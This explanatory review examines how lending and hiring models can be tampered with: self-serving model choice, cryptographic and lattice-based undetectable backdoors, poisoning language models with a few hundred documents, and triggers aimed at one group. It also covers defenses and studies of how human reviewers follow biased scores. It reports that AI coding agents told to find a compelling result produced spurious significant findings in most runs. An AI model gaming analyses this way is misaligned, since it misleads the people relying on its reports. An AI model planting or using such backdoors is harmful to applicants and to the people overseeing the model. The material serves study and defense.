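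That argument does not excuse the operator who keeps a model because it rejects a personal enemy. The firm would have applied its criterion regardless of who gained or lost, while the operator chose a person first and then looked for a model that would reject them. Both could end up with the same model, so the evidence has to come from how they searched.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that could withstand this kind of scrutiny. Before the search starts, the firm fixes a randomized training procedure, the disparity it wants to reduce, the cost c of training one more model and the value b of each unit of improvement. It stops when the expected improvement from another model is at most c/b. If a model costs $200 to train and the firm values each percentage point at $10,000, it stops once it expects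 to gain no more than 0.02 points. The firm doesn't know the expected improvement, so the method calculates an upper limit that holds with high probability, which the firm can show to a court. The firm must then use the model with the smallest measured disparity, so nobody can choose a model based on which applicants it rejects.

In tests on credit and housing data, the gain from each new model fell to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases was tiny after fewer than 10. Hays and colleagues suggest that a regulator could question a firm that trained a million models when a hundred would have achieved nearly as much. Investigators can use this as a rough guide, but only for repeated runs of one fixed procedure. A developer who compares six types of model with many settings may have good reason to train far more than 60.

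Even with a declared goal, a developer can cheat by choosing the test data afterward. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, trained four types of model on Boston mortgage records to reduce the gap in selection rates between men and women, and repeated this with ten random splits into training and test data. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, 20.1 points, about twice that of the others. Yet on one split its gap was 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A lender that reported only that split could present its least fair type of model as its fairest. A lender that tested only once could make the same mistake by accident. Ganesh and colleagues likewise note in their review that developers can game a fairness measure without meaning to, by fitting their models too closely to it.

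The boundary is harder to draw when software makes the choices. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading AI coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported significant results in 54 to 98 percent of runs, compared with about 5 percent expected from a valid test chosen in advance.

To measure this bias, Gunsilius and colleagues restart the agent on many random subsamples of the data. They divide how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favorable by how often it picks that analysis overall. If this ratio is λ, then

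P(p-value ≤ t | the agent chose this analysis) = λt,

where the analysis, if fixed in advance, would give a p-value of t or less with probability t. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, one agent explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but its ratio was still 2.42. A reported p-value of 0.03 would then really be worth about 0.07. Another agent, working on minimum-wage data, stuck to the same analysis every time.

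These experiments concern statistical tests in economics, and nobody has shown that agents choose lending models this way. But Chou and colleagues think that an agent told to optimize some measure could make a self-serving choice, or even a direct edit, without being asked. The applicant would suffer the same harm, but if no person intended the change, it would not be deliberate tampering.

### Settling a dispute between two models

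A refused applicant who suspects a self-serving choice of model could commission a second, equally accurate model that approves them. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that such a conflict can be resolved if the models disagree about enough people. One person's probability of repaying can't be checked, because that person either repays or doesn't, but the average probability for a large group can be checked against the share who repay.

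Their procedure, Reconcile, collects the people to whom one model gives a clearly higher score than the other. Suppose the first model gives 200 such people an average chance of repaying of 70 percent, the second gives them 40 percent, and 62 percent actually repaid. The second model is further off, so the procedure raises its scores for all 200 by 22 points. If the models still differ too much, the next round might lower the first model's scores by 8 points. Each correction reduces the corrected model's Brier score by

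(the group's share of all people) × (the size of the shift)²,

which is 0.1 × 0.22² = 0.0048 if the 200 are a tenth of the total. Since the Brier score can't fall below zero, the process has to end, and it ends with two models that nearly agree about nearly everyone. Roth and colleagues emphasize that this guarantees agreement and not truth. If both models wrongly refuse the same good applicant, the procedure has nothing to correct.

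Reconcile works very well on models that nobody chose for a hidden purpose. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran it 4,517 times on pairs of models that differed in type, training records or inputs. It always finished within seven rounds, and the disagreement nearly always fell to zero. However, they counted a disagreement only if two predictions differed by more than 20 percentage points. If two models gave an applicant scores of 45 and 60 percent, that would count as agreement, even though with a threshold of 50 percent one model would refuse the applicant and the other would approve them.

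Chou and colleagues used a stricter limit of 5 points and looked at the final decisions. For each person, they paired the honest analyst's model with whichever model in the set of equally good models most strongly reversed the decision. They compared this partner with one drawn at random from the same set.

| Data | Reversal wins, chosen partner | Reversal wins, random partner | Still disputed, chosen partner | Still disputed, random partner |
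|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.1% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 31.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult | 8.6% | 1.3% | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| German credit | 41.9% | 19.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |

In the HELOC dataset, about three-quarters of the cases with a chosen partner reverted to the original decision. In Adult, Reconcile left 71 percent of disagreements unresolved, although Chou and colleagues conclude that it typically resolves most of them. These percentages apparently cover only people whose decision some model could reverse, since the search in Adult had reached less than 5 percent of everyone tested.

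The manipulator won two to seven times as often with a chosen partner model as with a random one. That ratio overstates how vulnerable Reconcile is to a chosen partner, because a random partner often agrees with the original decision from the start. Chou and colleagues deliberately kept those cases in the average because finding a partner that disagrees is part of what the manipulator gains by choosing. If only one random partner in five disagreed with a given decision, the manipulator would win five times as often with a chosen partner even if Reconcile treated all disagreeing partners alike.

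The experiment did not cover direct edits, and Reconcile is poorly suited to them. It stops once the share of people the models differ about falls to a set limit, which was 2 percent in the experiment. An edit that changes the prediction for one applicant in a thousand is far below that limit, and a single applicant has no average outcome to compare with the predictions.

For the few people whose cases remain unresolved, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using the more favorable of the two predictions. They consider this practical because such cases would be rare. But these cases are two to four times as common when the partner model is deliberately chosen as when it is random. If a bank always used the more favorable prediction for disputed applicants, anyone able to fit a few thousand models could turn a refusal into a loan.

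## Can a hidden trigger be planted that no test will find?

Someone who plants a backdoor in a model can decide later whom to help or harm, whereas a direct edit or a self-serving choice of model affects people the tamperer picked in advance. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside firm to train its loan model. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount, and it does well when the bank tests it on past applications. But the firm has built in a secret rule that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by changing the last few digits of the loan amount. The firm could sell approvals by telling a customer to ask for, say, $20,013.72 instead of $20,000.

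### What counts as undetectable

In this account, a backdoor consists of two procedures. One trains the altered model h̃ and produces a secret key. The other uses the key to turn an applicant's record x into a slightly different record x′, for which the model gives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test T can tell h̃ from a model h that the firm trained honestly:

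|P(T flags h̃) − P(T flags h)| ≈ 0.

A test's advantage is the difference between the share of backdoored models it flags and the share of clean models it flags. A test that flags 56 percent of backdoored models and 44 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.12, while guessing has an advantage of zero. "Efficient" excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every key.

In a black-box test, the bank can only submit records and read the decisions. Under full inspection, or white-box access, it also sees every parameter and all the training data. To go undetected in either case, the backdoor can't noticeably reduce accuracy, because the bank can measure accuracy. Records that set off the trigger must therefore be extremely rare among ordinary applications.

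### A signature in the small digits

To withstand black-box tests, the firm can use a digital signature, which computers use to check that a software update comes from its maker. The signer uses a secret key to turn a message into a code, called a signature. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but nobody can produce a valid one without the secret key. The firm adds a checking routine to the model. The routine treats the main part of each application as the message and the small digits as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid.

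This works with any type of model. It requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. A bank that submitted test applications for years would have practically no chance of finding a valid signature. Customers couldn't make one for a friend either, because each signature is valid for only one application.

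A loan application has little room for such a code, though. If the code had only four digits, the bank could find it by submitting 10,000 versions of one application. A common type of signature has 512 bits, or about 154 decimal digits, so the firm would have to spread it over many fields. A photograph or a long résumé has more room. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a working version for image classifiers. Its main drawback is that checking the signature takes a lot of computation.

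Full inspection exposes this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checking routine, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) notes that an inspector could easily find it in the parameters. The inspector still couldn't forge a signature, but the bank would know enough to reject the model.

### Randomness that only looks random

To survive full inspection, the firm must leave nothing in the model that looks different from an honest firm's work. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for a method called random Fourier features, in which the score for a record x is

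score(x) = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)),

and a positive score means approval. To calculate gᵢ · x, the model multiplies each fact in the record by a number from the list gᵢ and adds up the results. An honest trainer draws the lists gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random, never changes them, and uses the loan files only to fit the weights wᵢ.

The dishonest firm first picks a secret change k, then draws the lists so that every gᵢ · k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to a record moves each angle by an odd number of half turns, which reverses the sign of its cosine. If two terms of −0.6 and 0.2 gave an applicant a score of −0.4, they become 0.6 and −0.2, the score becomes 0.4, and the model approves the loan. Adding k to an approved applicant's record would turn the approval into a refusal.

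The firm can then hand over the parameters, the training data and even a proof that it ran the prescribed algorithm correctly. To detect the tampering, an inspector would have to tell the rigged lists from ordinary random ones without knowing k. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Cryptographers use these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer, from the same researchers, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the task of detecting a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

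The weakness of this backdoor is that k is the same for everybody, so a customer who compares the two versions of their application learns k and can resell it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider without the key can efficiently outperform the firm at fooling the lattice-based version. If so, the firm can sell little that others couldn't find themselves.

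### From theorem to working code

The 2022 paper proved that the attack was possible but did not include a program to carry it out. In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the lattice-based version with two standard Python libraries, as described in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. Their main test model took 64 facts about each case and used 1,200 random lists. The key changed ten of those facts.

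At first the key reversed only 86.9 percent of decisions. The program had picked the loosest setting that met one of the theorem's conditions, which left the products gᵢ · k too far from a half. A stricter setting raised the figure to 99.8 percent. But with that setting and longer keys, the simplest way of drawing the rigged numbers would have taken 10 to 100 million attempts per model, so the researchers derived a formula for drawing them directly.

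The backdoored model was right 68.8 percent of the time and an honest one 68.4 percent, and none of six statistical tests found a difference between them. To check whether the tests were sensitive enough, Collins and colleagues also compared two honest models, and again the tests found no difference. This shows only that the tests don't raise many false alarms, not whether they could detect a backdoor. The researchers also did not show that the lattice problem is hard with so few variables, or try an inspector who chooses each query based on earlier answers.

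Their model would be a poor one for lending. A random key reversed about 49 percent of decisions, so a bank that tried a few random changes as large as the key would see that the model was erratic, even if it never found the real key. The changes were also large, typically about 2 units in each of the ten facts, according to the formula for the key. If a lender had put its data on a standard scale, that would be two standard deviations, enough to move someone from an average income to the top few percent. Nobody could hide a change that large in the last digits of a loan amount. Collins and colleagues point out that repeated use might also leave traces, because the same change would recur in otherwise unrelated applications.

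### Deeper networks and language models

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result that a backdoor can be undetectable even under full inspection to any neural network that its maker obfuscates before release. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but nobody can understand it, and a vendor might use it to protect trade secrets. The method combines signatures with indistinguishability obfuscation, an especially strong form that hides the routine for checking them. Words have no spare digits to carry the signal, so for language models the method hides it in the text by steganography, which conceals a message inside an innocent-looking one.

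This construction is purely theoretical, because known methods for such strong obfuscation are far too slow. The backdoored model is also indistinguishable only from an honest model obfuscated in the same way, so a bank can avoid the problem by refusing to buy obfuscated models.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden trigger in ready-made image classifiers of the kind people download. They added a faint pattern to the parameters of the final layers, covered it with random noise, and proved that finding the pattern is at least as hard as sparse PCA. On a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked on 93.5 to 99.6 percent of images, depending on the type of network. Across all their experiments, three detection programs had an average advantage over chance of only 0.12.

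But accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to about 8 points, which a client who had the original model would probably notice. The proof also compares the backdoored model with a clean model that contains similar noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that a fair detector must accept the noisy clean model, since it makes the same decisions as the original. An inspector who knows that honest trainers don't add such noise might reasonably reject both models.

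Bogdanov and colleagues hide their backdoor even from an inspector with unlimited computing power. Their networks can have many layers, but the first must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses n inputs into m. The later layers must roughly preserve differences between inputs, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The trainer picks a secret list z of ones and minus ones, then draws the first layer so that it maps z to nearly zero. The records x and x + z therefore get nearly the same output. Ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor, an inspector's advantage in detecting the backdoor is at most √(m/n), which is 0.01 if the layer compresses a million inputs into 100.

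This trigger would be less useful to the bank's dishonest trainer, who wants to change a record's score while barely changing the record. It keeps the score the same when every field has changed. The researchers' demonstration used small pictures of clothing and compressed 784 inputs into 256, so √(m/n) is 0.57 and the theorem guarantees little secrecy. The researchers leave an exact estimate to future work. A loan file with a few dozen facts has even less room for compression.

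| Construction | Models it covers | Hidden from | What the hiding relies on | Can a buyer reuse the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | Black-box tests | One-way functions | No |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, rigged randomness | Random Fourier features | Full inspection | Lattice problems | Yes |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated neural networks | Full inspection | One-way functions and strong obfuscation | No |
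| Choudhary and colleagues | Ready-made image classifiers | Full inspection | Sparse PCA | Yes |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random first layer | Full inspection with unlimited computing | Statistics alone | Yes |

Of these constructions, only the signature method applies to the tree-based models that many lenders use, and full inspection exposes it. A lender that can inspect its own small model is therefore in a much better position than readers might conclude from these theorems.

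### Favors and grudges

An undetectable trigger does not change decisions about ordinary applicants, because any such change would reveal it. It can help people who pay for an altered application, or harm people whose files somebody else can alter. A clerk at a credit bureau could add a few cents to an enemy's recorded debt to get that person's application refused, and the victim would see a file that looked almost entirely correct.

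Like other tampering that targets individuals, such sales would barely change the usual fairness figures, even if every buyer belonged to the same group. Suppose a lender has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants and approves 60 percent of each. If the trainer sells approvals to 100 men whom the model would have refused, the men's selection rate rises to 62 percent and the impact ratio falls to 0.97. The ratio would drop below 0.8 only after more than 750 sales. Such a backdoor can be used for fraud and personal revenge, but it doesn't by itself make a model unfair to a whole group.

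Some backdoors need no altered files. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) imagine that the US tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud, and the vendor has secretly built in lists of names. The model always clears the vendor's friends and usually sends people on a blacklist to a human auditor. This backdoor affects only the people on the lists, and a model that never sees names or other identifying details couldn't apply the lists so easily.

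### Triggers that harm one group

A trigger could cause widespread unfairness if somebody added it to every file, for instance by having the employer's or lender's own intake software place a faint mark on each scanned document. Researchers have built backdoors that would then harm only one group. *Anchoring Bias* (Luo and Shu, 2026) names two earlier examples, TrojFair for image classifiers and BadFair for text models, and extends the idea to models that read images and text together.

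Luo and Shu's main experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The trigger was a faint pattern over the image plus some added text, meant to make the model diagnose melanoma in women while leaving its answers about men unchanged. They poisoned 10 percent of the training data and trained the model so that the trigger hardly changed its internal representation of men's images but pushed women's images into a separate cluster. Users often retrain a downloaded model, which tends to erase backdoors, so the researchers simulated such updates and adjusted the trigger after each one.

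The table gives the share of correct answers with one common method of updating.

| Stage | Women, no trigger | Men, no trigger | Women, trigger | Men, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After planting | 83.9% | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% |
| After one update | 93.3% | 94.0% | 60.6% | 90.7% |
| After two updates | 96.1% | 95.5% | 62.3% | 93.2% |

The final gap between men and women was about 31 points with the trigger and less than one point without it. TrojFair and BadFair produced larger gaps at first, but after two updates those gaps had shrunk to 8.8 and 6.4 points. In another test, a common defense, removing 30 percent of the network's neurons, reduced the gap from 14.6 to 5.7 points but did not eliminate the backdoor. Mixing old training data into the updates, which helps a model retain what it learned earlier, widened the gap.

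The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because Luo and Shu report final gaps of 28 to 33 points in one experiment and 58 to 69 points in another that appears to use the same model, data and update methods. They tested only medical images and photographs of faces. A model can often infer a person's sex from a photograph, but a loan file may contain few clues to it, which would make it harder to aim a trigger at one group.

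An audit on clean files would miss a trigger that the intake software adds later. A sound audit therefore has to use the files exactly as the live system passes them to the model, with any added text and any changes made by scanning or formatting.

### Using a bias that is already there

In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) produced a similar effect without changing the model. They took a commercial-grade classifier that labels images as safe or unsafe for work and searched for an image filter that would make its labels depend on who was pictured. Their program started with 32 random filters that changed the brightness, color, compression or shape of parts of the image. It kept the ones that best separated two groups of faces, then combined and varied them over hundreds of rounds.

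With the best filter, the classifier mostly answered "unsafe" for one group and "safe" for the other. It separated faces labeled Black from faces labeled white with 73, 84 and 86 percent accuracy in three runs. Accuracy was only 64 to 66 percent for sex and for age above or below 25, where guessing would give 50 percent. An employer that screened video interviews could in principle use such a filter to turn a model's slight sensitivity to race into systematic rejections without altering the vendor's model.

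The method can work even when the model isn't already unfair. Cerreta and Costa also used a filter to make a handwritten-digit classifier tell the letter A from B with 96 percent accuracy. The filter exploits any consistent difference in how the model responds to two kinds of input, so retraining a model to be fairer on normal images may not be enough to prevent the attack.

The search took about five hours on a desktop computer and needed on the order of ten million queries. An outsider could not submit that many job applications, but an operator with its own copy of the model could run the search privately. Cerreta and Costa conclude that nobody can currently counter such attackers effectively. That seems premature, because they didn't test several countermeasures they list. A vendor could limit the number of queries, watch for long series of near-identical images, or check before release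 whether simple filters shift the results for one group more than for another. A table of loan data also offers far fewer ways to disguise a change than an image does.

### How few documents it takes

Language models now screen résumés, and their makers train them on enormous amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attack's success depends much more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

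Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, to make the model write gibberish whenever the phrase appeared in a prompt. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.00016 percent.

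Ordinary data poisoning differs because genuine records counteract the false ones. In the example of the 40 middle-income women, a larger file would have held more genuine records of women who repaid, so it would have needed more poison. But no genuine document contains the secret phrase, so adding clean text doesn't contradict what the model has learned about it. This probably explains much of the result, though Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples.

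An employer might retrain a ready-made language model on its own past hiring decisions. When Souly and colleagues retrained existing models to refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also cite a study by Wan and colleagues in which 100 poisoned examples made a model treat a chosen word or phrase as negative. If that phrase were the name of a college or a neighborhood, the trigger would affect applicants who never knew about it, and could harm some protected groups much more than others.

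Nobody in these experiments poisoned a résumé screener. An outsider can put any phrase in a résumé, but the trigger works only if the training data links that phrase to the desired outcome, and the employer records who got the job. An insider or a contractor who labels the data could do this more easily. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a trigger planted in the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trigger.

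A trigger planted through training examples can't have the cryptographic protection that a dishonest trainer can give a trigger. Kaneko (2026) proves this in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. If 250 labeled examples are enough to teach a model which inputs contain the trigger, a defender with 250 labeled examples of the same kind can use the same training to get a model that recognizes it too. In tests on four language models, Kaneko found that rules that were easy to plant were also easy to recover, and that a rule too hard for the defender to learn could not be planted.

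The result assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger at work. If the trigger is a rare phrase, finding the first few examples may be the hardest part. The result also doesn't apply if the trainer rigs the random numbers or writes the backdoor directly into the parameters.

### Removing a trigger without finding it

If a bank can't tell whether its model has a backdoor, it can still try to make any backdoor useless. The simplest approach is to train the model a little more on clean data. Choudhary and colleagues found that this weakened their trigger in some networks, but not reliably. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that a malicious trainer can rebuild any neural network so that the usual training method never changes it. A bank would have good reason to be suspicious if it noticed that further training left the model's parameters exactly the same.

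**Input noise.** The bank can score many slightly altered copies of each application and average the results:

smoothed score(x) = average of score(x + random noise).

If a customer asks for $20,013.72 and the bank scores 100 copies with amounts up to $500 higher or lower, nearly all the copies lose the secret digits and the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this neutralizes any trigger that changes the record by much less than the noise does. But a trainer who knows how much noise to expect can design a trigger that needs a larger change, or add error correction so that the signature still works. More noise also obscures real differences between applicants. To mask the key that Collins and colleagues built, a bank would have to change ten facts by more than two standard deviations each, which would make the scores nearly meaningless. Noise is also hard to apply to names, addresses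 and yes-or-no facts.

The 2024 paper by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues raises a further objection. A trainer who wants to harm one known person can corrupt the model's answers for every record close to that person's. The model then gives the wrong answer for all the noisy copies, and its accuracy hardly changes because few real applicants have similar records.

**Self-correction.** Their alternative is to avoid asking the model about the applicant's own record or anything near it. The idea comes from a method for using a faulty calculator. Suppose a calculator adds and subtracts correctly except on a random 15 percent of questions. To add 20 and 30, the user picks a random number such as 57, asks for 20 + 57 and 30 − 57, and then asks the calculator to add the two answers. All three answers are correct at least 55 percent of the time, so if the user repeats this with new random numbers,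 the most common result will almost certainly be right, even though the user never learns which questions the calculator gets wrong.

A bank could do something similar if the chance of repayment rose or fell in a straight line with each fact about the applicant. For an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $10,000, it could ask the algorithm to score two invented people, one with $52,000 and $4,000 and the other with $28,000 and $16,000. Their records average out to the applicant's, so their scores should average out to the applicant's score. Neither invented record contains the applicant's trigger. In the actual method, each question looks like an ordinary case on its own, and the many answers are combined so that a few deliberately wrong ones can't distort the result much.

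Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that self-correction works when the true outcomes are close to a linear or polynomial function. For yes-or-no data, their method produces an entire clean model if the outcomes are close to a function with a few dominant patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. It removes a trigger without anyone having to find it, which they compare to washing germs off one's hands. Real repayment data may not be so simple, and if they are, the bank could probably train a simple model itself instead of using the outside firm. Self-correction also can't remove bias that runs through the whole model, because the answers about invented applicants would contain it too.

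**Trusted randomness.** The bank can stop the trainer from choosing the random numbers used in training. It could supply the numbers itself, require a proof that the trainer drew them fairly, or have several independent servers generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. The bank would also need a cryptographic proof that the trainer used these numbers and followed the agreed procedure. Together, these measures would stop the random-feature backdoors, including the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, which changes only how the trainer draws the first layer. They would also prevent an outside trainer from trying many random seeds and keeping a convenient one.

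Producing such a proof takes considerably more computing than the training itself. More basically, the bank must already know exactly which procedure it wants the trainer to run. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this realistic when the client is only renting computers. But many lenders and employers hire a vendor because they don't know how to build the model, and the 2022 paper leaves the problem open for them.

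## Would the people who act on the scores notice?

A university that can't verify how its vendor trained a model may still count on its own staff to notice unfair scores. An admissions officer who reads a brilliant application that got a low score can ignore the score, which protects that applicant. But to expose the tampering, the officer would also have to suspect the model and tell somebody.

### Two scores for the same applicant

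During the 2021–22 admissions season, Lee and colleagues tested how much officers at a highly selective US university depended on a model's scores. The university had stopped requiring standardized tests during the pandemic, and its officers wanted another quick signal. Next to each application, they saw a number from 1 to 10 showing which tenth of the model's score range the applicant fell in. They could use it to decide which files to read earlier or to catch a strong file they might otherwise overlook. The university never admitted or rejected anyone on the score alone.

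Giving some applicants deliberately bad scores would have been unethical, so the researchers trained two models by the same method, one on the previous year's applications and the other on those of the previous two years. Given an admitted applicant and a rejected one, one model ranked the admitted applicant higher 86.9 percent of the time, and the other 87.8 percent. Yet the two models put 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants, or 73.2 percent, in different tenths of the ranking. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and didn't know which model it was.

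Among the applicants the models disagreed about, the researchers estimated

sensitivity = P(admitted | higher score shown) − P(admitted | lower score shown).

About 4.4 percent of applicants were admitted when officers saw the higher score, and 4.0 percent when they saw the lower one. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large (0.42 percentage points) about one time in five.

The experiment rules out effects much larger than one percentage point. An effect of one full point would still be a quarter of these applicants' chances of admission, or about 70 lost places among the roughly 7,150 people whose lower score the officers saw. The officers clearly didn't just follow the score, but it may have influenced them a little.

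If they had leaned on it heavily, the effect should have grown with the distance between the two scores. The admission rates in the paper give this breakdown:

| Gap between the scores, in tenths | Applicants | Admitted, higher score shown | Admitted, lower score shown | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | 4.6% | 5.1% | −0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | 4.9% | 3.7% | +1.2 |
| 3 | 2,213 | 4.0% | 1.6% | +2.4 |
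| 4 | 1,156 | 3.7% | 3.3% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 462 | 0.4% | 4.7% | −4.3 |
| 6 | 164 | 2.4% | 1.2% | +1.2 |

The paper's overall estimate is correct, but its breakdown reverses the sign of the difference for the half of applicants whom the first model rated higher. With the signs corrected, a higher score seems to have helped applicants whose two scores differed by two or three tenths. The result at three tenths would rarely arise by chance, but the result at five tenths is almost as unlikely and goes in the opposite direction, so there is still no steady trend.

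Neither model had been tampered with, and their average scores were almost identical, so officers never saw a whole group's scores pushed down, as they might with a tampered model. The closest thing to a group shift was a difference of about 0.05 in how the two models scored applicants from underrepresented minorities. For these applicants, the estimated effect of seeing the higher score was 1.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points, which is too imprecise to be reassuring.

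Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers mostly ignored the score or took it seriously but discounted small differences. Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, but the models had learned to predict this university's admission decisions, so that pattern would have appeared even if nobody had looked at the scores. Officers who ignore a score are unlikely to discover that somebody has tampered with it.

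### Recommendations with a deliberate bias

The results are very different when people get a plain recommendation and little time. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 Americans screened résumés online for 16 jobs, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were qualified white men, two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified man. Anyone who avoided the unqualified man therefore had to pick more men from one group than from the other.

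The researchers invented the AI's recommendations. They based the "moderate" bias on how strongly three real language models preferred white candidates, and tested the same bias in reverse. With the "severe" bias, the AI recommended everyone from one group and no one from the other. The results for the high-paid jobs were as follows.

| Recommendations | AI favored white candidates | People favored white candidates |
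|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

People who had shown no preference of their own reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. For low-paid jobs, they went along with the severe bias about 85 percent of the time. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* quotes Wilson as saying that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The table suggests that people accept even obvious bias, because they followed the AI nine times out of ten when it recommended only one race.

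Distrusting the AI's recommendations did little to stop participants from following them. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were still far less likely to favor white candidates for high-paid jobs when the AI recommended only non-white candidates. Experience in hiring made no clear difference either, though probably few participants were professional recruiters. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before the screening shifted some choices by about 13 percent, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

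The design made the recommendations easy to follow. All four qualified candidates were about equally good, so nothing in their résumés contradicted the AI, and the participants had no stake in who got the job. The analysis also left out 345 of the 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unqualified candidate, and 429 more because of a mistake in the recommendations. The 90 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a model rejected an outstanding candidate, though a better one for similar applicants near the threshold.

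Professionals with money at stake were harder to sway. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed.

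Some of the professionals got advice from a model that ignored sex and nationality. Others got advice from a model that used both and strongly favored men, and the researchers warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The two groups followed the advice equally often, so the warning had no visible effect, but neither group followed it much. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

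This weak influence still reversed the professionals' preference for women. Without AI, they favored women over otherwise similar men, but with the discriminatory model they favored men. With the fair model they had no clear preference. A manager who saw staff overrule a model almost half the time would probably think they were using their own judgment, and could miss that the model had changed which sex they favored.

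### Why some reviewers resist

| | Admissions officers | Résumé screeners | European professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 19,545 applications | 1,526 rounds | About 16,900 choices |
| What they could read | Full files with essays and letters | Five short résumés in four minutes | Six facts about each applicant |
| What the model gave them | A score from 1 to 10 | Recommended or not | Grades for each fact and overall |
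| Influence of the model | Too small to detect | Up to 90% agreement | About 55% agreement, enough to reverse a gap |

These studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters most. Expertise probably helps, but the model still influenced the European professionals, who had plenty of it. The officers also had much more information. Unlike six facts that the model has already used, an essay or a teacher's letter can give a reader a reason to disagree with a score.

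Other field studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues support this explanation. Staff on a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in, and call screeners reduced it to 9 percent. But in Kentucky, judges overruled a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Human discretion can therefore add its own bias, which would also make it harder to trace an unfair result to the model.

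The time people have to review candidates also matters. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared candidate lists on a real recruitment platform and found that recruiters who searched by hand produced lists that were fairer to both sexes than the AI's, and fairer still when they deliberated more. In their résumé experiment, Wilson and colleagues set a limit of about a minute per qualified résumé to match real screening. An employer that buys a model to save time is likely to leave its recruiters in conditions closer to those of that experiment than to those of the admissions office.

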